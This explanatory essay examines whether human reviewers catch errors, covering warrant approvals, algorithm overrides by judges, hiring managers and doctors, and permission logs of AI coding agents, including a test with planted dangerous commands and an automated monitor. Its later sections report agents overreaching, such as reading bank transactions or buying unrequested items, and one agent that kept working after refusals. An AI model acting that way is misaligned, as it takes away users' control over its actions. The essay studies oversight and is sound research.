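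The surveillance court's staff lawyers have a week for most applications, while a Utah judge on warrant duty usually works alone and may get the request in the middle of the night. Quick decisions were also common before the electronic system. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found a median time of two minutes and twelve seconds.

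Short reviews could be adequate if the applications were simple. Judges and academics who saw early versions of the results raised this objection, and de Figueiredo and colleagues tested several forms of it. Applications to take blood from a suspected drunk driver, for instance, are short and nearly identical, and alcohol disappears from the blood while the officer waits. Some applications are near-copies of others, as when officers investigate several members of a group. A judge who has already refused an application may need to check only the part that was wrong. Removing each of these categories made little difference to the median approval time.

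| Approved warrants included | Median review time |
|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Drunk-driving cases only | 1 min 58 s |
| All except drunk-driving cases | 3 min 11 s |
| All except near-copies (similarity of 0.9 or more) | 2 min 38 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |

De Figueiredo and colleagues also compared review times with the length of the officer's sworn statement, or affidavit. The median affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges probably read legal documents faster, so they tried speeds of up to 650 words a minute. Even at those speeds, a substantial share of the reviews were too short for the judge to have read the whole affidavit. They concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved applications.

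Judges replied that they don't need to read everything, because an affidavit includes standard wording and the officer's qualifications. To allow for this, the researchers trained a language model to extract the facts of each case, which cut the median length to 465 words. An average adult could read that in about two minutes, so a judge who read only the facts could finish a typical application within the median review time. This is the best answer to the claim that judges aren't reading, but it works only if judges spend longer on applications with more facts.

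Judges hardly seemed to spend more time on longer warrants. The correlation between review time and length was 0.069 for the full text and 0.066 for the facts alone, where zero means no linear relationship and one a perfect one. Miguel de Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) that the weak correlation suggested "a perfunctory reading". The correlation is less conclusive than it sounds, because extreme values can weaken it and at least one approval in the data took 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the file open. When the researchers controlled for the judge, the district, the type of case and the time, longer warrants did take more time to review, but only about a minute for every 600 extra words, which is skimming speed.

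The Utah courts dispute the study. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they say that they pointed out inaccuracies in the data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the authors chose not to make the suggested corrections. By the courts' own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. In 2019, after earlier reports of quick approvals led to a proposal for reform, the courts said there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's constitutional rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019).

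The 12-minute figure is a mean and the three-minute figure is a median, so they don't contradict each other. A few very long reviews can pull a mean far above what is typical. In the study's data, the mean was almost 23 minutes, but it fell to nine after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. Earlier data from the same system show a similar pattern. Utah Public Radio reported an average of about eight minutes for roughly 9,400 warrants approved in the year from April 2017, although judges approved nearly 60 per cent of them in less than three minutes.

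A more serious objection is that the recorded times may be too short. Some judges said that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but they admit that their version of the data would probably not show it. It would take a lot of restarts to bring the median down to three minutes. The courts, which run the system, could settle the question by publishing its full logs.

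Time is only indirect evidence, so the researchers also read some of the warrants the judges had approved. In a random sample of 231, they found several with thin grounds or too broad a scope, but they don't give a count from which to calculate an error rate. They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to let police search at night without knocking, based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another warrant, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone without saying whose it was. The researchers think that mistake was probably harmless, but anyone who had read the warrant would have noticed it.

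More time wouldn't solve every problem, for the same reason as in the surveillance court. De Figueiredo and colleagues open with the case of Breonna Taylor, whom police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot dead in her home in 2020. The judge who approved the search reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes. But investigators later found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and a judge who spends longer reading an application won't necessarily detect a lie in it.

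### Learning the judge instead of the standard

De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that the approval rate is partly due to officers learning what judges expect, since officers want quick approvals and gain little from applications that fail. Utah's judges also refuse often enough for officers to learn from the refusals. The median denial took almost seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval, even though a judge could in principle stop at the first missing element. The researchers think judges start out expecting to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong.

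However, the officers were also learning about individual judges. Several told the researchers that they knew which judges to avoid and had held applications back until a more favourable one came on duty. Weingast and Moran's test would detect this as a response, since officers changed what they submitted when the reviewer changed. But officers could change the timing of an application without making it any stronger.

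Approval rates varied enough to make it worthwhile for officers to wait for a lenient judge. Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. Most judges found at least 4 or 5 per cent of applications deficient, and de Figueiredo and colleagues argue that those who found none may be treating review as a formality. Maximo Langer, a law professor who reviewed the study for Jotwell, finds their concerns persuasive. The argument is stronger if officers who wait are saving weak applications for lenient judges, because those judges then receive a worse mix of cases than their colleagues and still approve almost all of them. In that case, the judges' standards differ by more than their approval rates do.

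Applicants' anticipation of a refusal therefore protects people only if applicants have no easy way around the strict reviewer. Utah's problem might also arise when several people at an AI developer can approve a release, or when an agent can put the same request to a different user.

### A review board that refused nothing

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review applies a similar process to AI research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who helped to create it, describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review*. The board was set up to consider risks to society, such as a surveillance tool that others could misuse, whereas university ethics boards normally consider risks to a study's participants. It worked with a Stanford programme that funds AI research, and researchers could not receive their grants until they completed the review.

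Applicants first wrote a statement of the harms their project might cause and how they would reduce them, so they had to anticipate the board's concerns before hearing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then commented, and could ask for further changes or a discussion before clearing the project. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

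The board reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent some back for more work but in the end refused none. Yet 58 per cent of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

This is some evidence that a board can change projects without refusing any, but it is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Few researchers answered, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 58 per cent figure runs from 37 to 77 per cent. They were also describing their own conduct to the people who ran the review, and might need the board's approval again. A researcher could truthfully report some influence after adding one sentence about data. To find out whether the projects became less risky, someone independent would have to compare the original plans with what the researchers went on to do.

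The board has an advantage over the two court systems here. Its process begins with a written statement and continues with written comments, so much of the material for such a comparison already exists.

### First drafts, withdrawals and changes

An organisation that claims its applicants anticipate refusals can test the claim if its records include first drafts. If applicants are learning the standard, their first drafts should improve with experience, and newcomers should do worse than veterans. In Utah, where more than 3,200 officers filed applications, one could check whether an officer's tenth application was less likely to fail than the first. A lower failure rate wouldn't be enough evidence, because officers could also achieve it by finding lenient judges. Someone would have to read the drafts, preferably without knowing which ones the reviewer had approved.

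Nobody can do that in Utah for the applications that failed. The courts told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they don't keep denied or withdrawn affidavits, and the state agency that runs the system said it deletes its copies 21 days after submission. The researchers had timestamps for the failures but no text, so they couldn't tell whether judges were refusing the worst applications or whether officers had fixed anything before trying again. The surveillance court keeps its lawyers' written analysis and the judge's notes on each application, which would be much better material for an audit, but outsiders can't see them.

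Records of withdrawn applications need to give the reason for each withdrawal as well as the total. An officer might withdraw an application because the judge signalled a refusal, because the suspect confessed, or because a more lenient judge will be on duty the next morning. Only the first of these is evidence of effective review. The records also need to show whether the officer resubmitted the application, because the first judge's objection had no effect if another judge approved the same text.

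A record of changes is useful if it shows what changed and who prompted it. The surveillance court's 24.4 per cent figure would be far more informative if it separated added explanations, narrower powers and corrected facts. The Inspector General's findings suggest that very few of the changes were corrected facts.

An AI company whose board has never vetoed a release could keep the same records. It would need to save the model and safety evidence as the team first submitted them, a list of launches that teams shelved before review, and the changes or conditions that the board required. Teams would have to record their reasons for shelving a launch at the time, because a company can easily claim later that it dropped a product for safety when the product actually lacked customers. Auditors could then check whether the models got safer between first submission and release. If the company kept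 only the final versions, it would, like the Utah courts, have a high approval rate and no way to show what its reviewers had prevented.

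## When people override AI recommendations, do they override the wrong ones?

When a person overrides an AI recommendation, the record shows both the machine's answer and the person's. If it later becomes clear which was right, researchers can check whether people overrode the machine when it was wrong. They have done this for child-protection staff, hiring managers, judges and doctors. Most of the field studies concern scoring tools from the 2010s, which were far simpler than current AI. The experiments with language models are recent.

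### A software fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a tool to give its child-welfare hotline staff, who decide which calls to investigate, a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call about possible abuse or neglect. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

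The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of real figures. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. For 11,802 referrals in which staff had a real choice, they recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with those they were shown.

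Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After social workers visited, the agency offered services in more than half of the under-scored cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that band.

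Staff were much worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated over-scored cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They overrode 43 per cent of mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34 per cent of all "mandatory" labels, but still investigated the other 57 per cent of families who were given the label by mistake.

None of this would have shown up in a simple count of investigations. The tool changed which families staff investigated, but they investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

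De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff could hear the caller and open the records behind the score, so they often had the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is an open question whether people hired later would do as well. They seem to have corrected many cases without discovering the fault, and may not have realised that any score was wrong, since an alarming call is a reason to investigate regardless of the score.

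The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what a working tool would have shown, so it measures how people cope with a malfunction and doesn't show whether they improve on the tool when it works. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied racial disparities in the same county. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9. That is a reason to value their discretion, although a narrower gap doesn't prove that each override was correct.

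### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that adopted a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training. After the firms adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer.

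The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. If managers made exceptions only when they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Instead, in data on 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, workers stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time when the manager who hired them had an exception rate one standard deviation higher.

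Hoffman and colleagues checked two explanations that wouldn't mean managers had overridden the wrong recommendations. One is that managers hired yellow applicants because all the green ones had turned the job down. The data don't include job offers, but the result held when the analysis covered only hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as hires. The other is that managers chose people who would leave sooner but work faster. The firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign of a sizeable gain.

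Higher-rated applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired first, but that estimate is imprecise. These managers usually didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from bad exceptions.

Bail decisions are harder to assess because a jailed defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. As with a vetoed AI release, nobody finds out whether detention was the right decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) addresses this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Some judges release nearly everyone in a given risk group, and their cases help show how the defendants whom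 stricter judges detained would have behaved if released.

The researchers then asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Holding that share fixed separates a judge's skill from strictness. If a judge is more lenient than the algorithm but agrees with it about who is riskier, the amount of misconduct would be the same under both.

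The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations, including 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

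The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would do little to tell them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The worse judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money.

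These results depend on the random assignment. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could only place the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm between 0 and 98 per cent, using the most and least favourable assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved. The results also depend on treating misconduct as the only thing that matters. The law in that city requires judges to do this, but many jobs that involve overseeing AI have several aims.

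Override rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive elections followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct barely changed. Judges may follow recommendations partly to protect themselves, because they can share the blame with the algorithm if a release goes badly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases, which fits this explanation.

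### Why a 95 per cent override rate can be reasonable

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and doses that are too high. A high override rate means that doctors go ahead with most of the orders that trigger a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. Taken alone, those rates suggest that doctors are ignoring a safety system.

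But many of the warnings are useless. The software may object to a drug that the patient has taken for years without trouble, or to a combination that the doctor already plans to monitor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3 per cent) were clinically relevant, in a review of drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have overridden about 93 per cent of them, and a doctor who clicked through everything would have overridden 100 per cent. An override rate above 90 per cent could therefore come from careful or careless doctors.

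Researchers therefore began asking pharmacists and doctors to read patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, and varied widely by type of alert. One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that experts judged appropriate |
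|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were sensible and almost none of the kidney overrides were. A hospital trying to reduce its override rate might have started with allergy warnings, where doctors were usually right to override them.

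The pattern doesn't hold reliably across hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95 per cent of the software's 4.4 million alerts. Experts who checked a sample found that allergy warnings were among those doctors most often overrode wrongly.

Expert review has its own weaknesses. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction warnings in primary care over the same three years as Nanji and colleagues. Doctors again overrode 60 per cent of the alerts, but experts judged 68 per cent of the sampled overrides appropriate, compared with 12 per cent in the table. The samples differed, but the higher figure is surprising because this sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The two panels may well have judged appropriateness by different standards.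 Doctors also choose their reasons from a menu, and they can select "will monitor", one of the most common answers, without monitoring anything.

The bad overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* raised patients' risk of heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors know best, but it can switch off the warnings they are right to ignore. That would also make the override rate on the remaining warnings more informative.

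### Wrong advice from language models

Researchers can plant errors in a language model's advice and see who catches them. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half received normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9 per cent with normal advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5 per cent of the time with normal advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice.

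The effect on the cases with deliberately flawed advice was probably larger than those averages suggest. Half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice, so if the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the other half would be about 28 points. Some doctors also never saw the bad advice, because only about 70 per cent chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

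However, the trial had no group working without AI, so the gap may partly reflect the good advice that the second group missed and partly the harm done by the bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that bad advice does mislead people. In its experiment, 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than without them. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained doctors, so it shows only that doctors who had taken the course were still vulnerable, not whether the course helped.

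Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded 46 doctors' answers to dermatology questions before showing them an AI system's answers with cited sources. The doctors could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. The most revealing cases are the 219 in which only the doctor or only the AI was right at first.

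| | Doctor went against the AI | Doctor went with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, doctor right at first (48) | 31 | 17 |
| AI right, doctor wrong at first (171) | 61 | 110 |

The doctors rejected 65 per cent of the wrong answers and 36 per cent of the right ones, so they were clearly better than chance at telling the two apart. Yet only 31 of their 92 overrides, about a third, were correct. When the AI is right in most disagreements, as it was here, even a fairly discerning reviewer will make more bad overrides than good ones. So an auditor who finds that two-thirds of a team's overrides were mistaken shouldn't conclude that the team has no skill.

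Doctors held firm against wrong AI answers far less often when they thought a cited source supported the answer. They held firm in 8 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to support it, and in 23 of 25 when none seemed to. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. Many AI products show sources so that people can check the answer, but here the sources may have helped to persuade doctors of wrong answers as well as right ones.

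Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

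There is less evidence about officials. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a task identifying military targets. They answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think military training may be the reason, but people who choose West Point may also differ from the public in other ways. The study was also a survey, without the time pressure or consequences of a real strike.

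### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good product would be. The Pakistani trial put errors in half of one group's cases, and nearly a third of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarce, so they may miss a larger share of a good product's errors than they did in these experiments.

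In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

So a reviewer's catch rate can fall along with the base rate, even though it is a constant in the arithmetic of rejection rates. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on cases of which half are bad, and they miss 7 per cent of the bad ones. It then gives them 10,000 real cases, of which 100 are bad. The company would expect them to miss seven, but if they behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss 30.

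A more accurate AI still reduces the number of bad cases that reviewers miss. If half of 10,000 cases had been bad, the same reviewers would have missed 350 of them. With the better AI, the number of bad cases fell by a factor of 50, but the number of misses fell by a factor of only about 12, because the reviewers caught a smaller share of the bad cases as the AI improved.

Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when targets are rare, people mostly become less willing to report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets changes much less. In the same year, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed that many misses in such experiments were hasty key presses that people could correct if allowed to change their last answer, which made the effect look like an artifact of the laboratory.

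Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) then found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They added mammograms with known results to a breast-screening clinic's normal workload, where few images show cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers there, compared with 12 per cent when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer. Airport security screeners have the same problem, because almost no bags contain a weapon.

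Reading an agent's plan or a model's safety report isn't the same as searching an image, so the exact percentages won't carry over. But research on automation has found a similar effect. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who see almost no mistakes may therefore approve nearly everything, both because there is little to reject and because they have become less likely to notice the mistakes that do occur.

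### Can a law require people to catch the machine's mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms in government. The policies assumed that officials could recognise and correct bad recommendations, but the research Green reviewed suggested that people usually couldn't. He argued that such policies could also do harm, because an agency could use a faulty algorithm and cite human oversight as the safeguard. When something went wrong, front-line workers would take the blame instead of the people who chose or built the system.

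The bail and hiring studies support him, and so does some newer medical evidence. Medical Economics reported in 2026 on a review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. If people don't improve on the AI's decisions on average, it is hard to see why a law should treat their signature as protection.

The main counterevidence comes from Allegheny County, where staff investigated many children whom a faulty tool had scored too low. The bail study seems to point the other way, but it involved a different kind of error. The bail algorithm was working as designed, and judges were trying to improve on its predictions of what people would do, which is hard for anyone. In Allegheny County, the tool was getting basic facts wrong, and staff could see the correct facts elsewhere. Someone might be good at catching such mistakes and still be bad at improving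 on a working algorithm's predictions.

Comparing average accuracy can understate what human overseers contribute. If an AI system is more accurate than its overseers on ordinary cases but fails badly when it receives corrupted data, removing the overseers would improve accuracy only until the data was corrupted. But overseers can catch such failures only if they have information that doesn't come from the AI, and the time and skill to use it. Staff who see only the AI's summary of a case would have no way to notice that the summary was wrong.

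Having separate information isn't enough either, since the bail judges had plenty that the algorithm lacked and most of them used it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Green's claim that people can't do this work is too broad, but that variation strengthens his proposal that agencies should have to show their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and open the evidence to public review.

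An agency could meet that demand more easily for its reviewers as a group than for each reviewer. Even with 37,855 cases, Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well a particular judge performed. They estimated that about a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm, but they could not reliably identify those judges.

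## What do the approval logs of AI agents show?

A coding agent usually pauses for the user's approval before running a command that could change something. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and turn off the prompt for similar commands, or refuse. Some prompts also let the user approve the command and hand later decisions to an automated check. Claude Code doesn't normally require approval for commands that only read files.

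An organisation can log every permission decision. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, each entry gives the time, the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and its source. In ordinary interactive sessions, the sources mean the following.

| Source in the log | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| config | A setting or saved rule settled it without a prompt, or the prompt failed | Either |
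| hook | The organisation's own script settled it | Either |
| user_temporary | The user chose "Yes", once or for the session | Accept |
| user_permanent | The user chose "Yes" and saved a rule for next time | Accept |
| user_reject | The user chose "No" | Reject |
| user_abort | The user closed the prompt without answering | Reject |

Only the last four rows record decisions by a person, so an auditor who divides all rejections by all entries will mix people's decisions with automatic ones. Closing a prompt counts as a rejection even if the user only wanted to type something else. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also logged some failed prompts as user rejections, so the update could have lowered a company's rejection rate even if its users behaved the same way.

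The entry has no field for how long the prompt was on the screen or why the user refused. It includes the text of the command only if the organisation turns on that setting, so an auditor may know that someone refused a command without knowing which one.

Two identical rejections can also have different effects. If the user chooses "No" and adds a comment, Claude receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. Without a comment, Claude Code normally stops. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals.

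### Three per cent of commands, 39 per cent of plans

Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concluded that many users were approving by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. A careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the commands were safe.

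The fall in refusals from 7 to 3 per cent is just as ambiguous, since better models and less attentive users are equally plausible causes. Saved rules probably don't explain it, because they remove prompts that users are happy to approve, which should raise the refusal rate on the remaining prompts.

Those rules mean the 97 per cent covers only part of what agents do. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Automatic approval also appears in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

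Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it edits anything. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan can determine hours of work, which justifies a few minutes of reading, and is easier to judge than an individual request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval designs and found that plans and displays of file changes gave users the most information, while the common prompt with a raw command on one line gave them the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

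However, rejecting a plan is often a request for changes rather than a refusal in the sense that rejecting a command is. In Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the option for turning down a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. Someone who wants a different database or fewer new files would choose it even if the plan was safe. If users sent back 64 plans for changes and eventually approved 100, the rejection rate would be 39 per cent even though no task was abandoned. Many of these rejections are closer to conditions than to vetoes, in the terms used for model releases.

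A user who rejects a bad plan also avoids the bad commands it would have led to, so later prompts contain fewer commands worth refusing. Approving a plan may make people less watchful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

The difference in rates therefore can't show how much more carefully people review plans. Anthropic could estimate this better by classifying the comments users attach to refusals as worries about harm or preferences about method. A better test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, then compare how many in each group caught it.

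### One dangerous command

Anthropic has run half of that test, on command prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

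143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance would normally move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The table also suggests that people would catch few of the commands that the check misses. At the same 13.6 per cent rate, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they refused six. Requiring both the tester and the check to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

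Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue. It fits the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where a third of the 107 software practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been those who had clicked through prompts fastest from the start.

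Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Shorter sessions or regular breaks might bring the later catch rate back up to 17 per cent, but that would still be very low.

Nobody could have worked out the 13.6 per cent catch rate from the 3 per cent rejection rate. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, so that 10,000 prompts include ten dangerous commands. Users as inattentive as the testers would refuse one or two of them, while users with a 90 per cent catch rate would refuse nine. Both groups would also refuse nearly 300 harmless commands, for reasons such as wanting the work done another way. If they refused the same number of those, their overall rejection rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A 3 per cent rejection rate would prove by itself that users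 catch no more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands only if about 22 per cent of all prompts were dangerous.

### How far the 13.6 per cent carries over

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them more willing to approve. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 82 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That is often sensible, because a command that would wipe a laptop does much less damage on a test machine. Most respondents (77 per cent) also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But the testers had no deadline of their own, which may have made them less willing to approve. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver something, described having the agent generate the code and not reading any of it.

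The two refusal rates also come from different people. Real users refused 3 per cent of their prompts, and testers refused 13.6 per cent of the planted commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. A rate of 3 per cent would mean they were somewhat better than chance at spotting danger, while 13.6 per cent would mean they were refusing at random.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of refusal and got a much better result. In this preregistered experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the task and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked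 59.6 per cent of the overreach and only about 6 per cent of the necessary actions.

Yan's task was easier than Anthropic's in several ways. Overreach made up 39 per cent of the actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, and people miss more of what they rarely see. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would allow an assistant to do, so permissions were on their minds. Whether people catch overreach also depends a lot on the action. Of the 34 who reviewed each action individually, 30 let the assistant make a call to the airport that they hadn't requested, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

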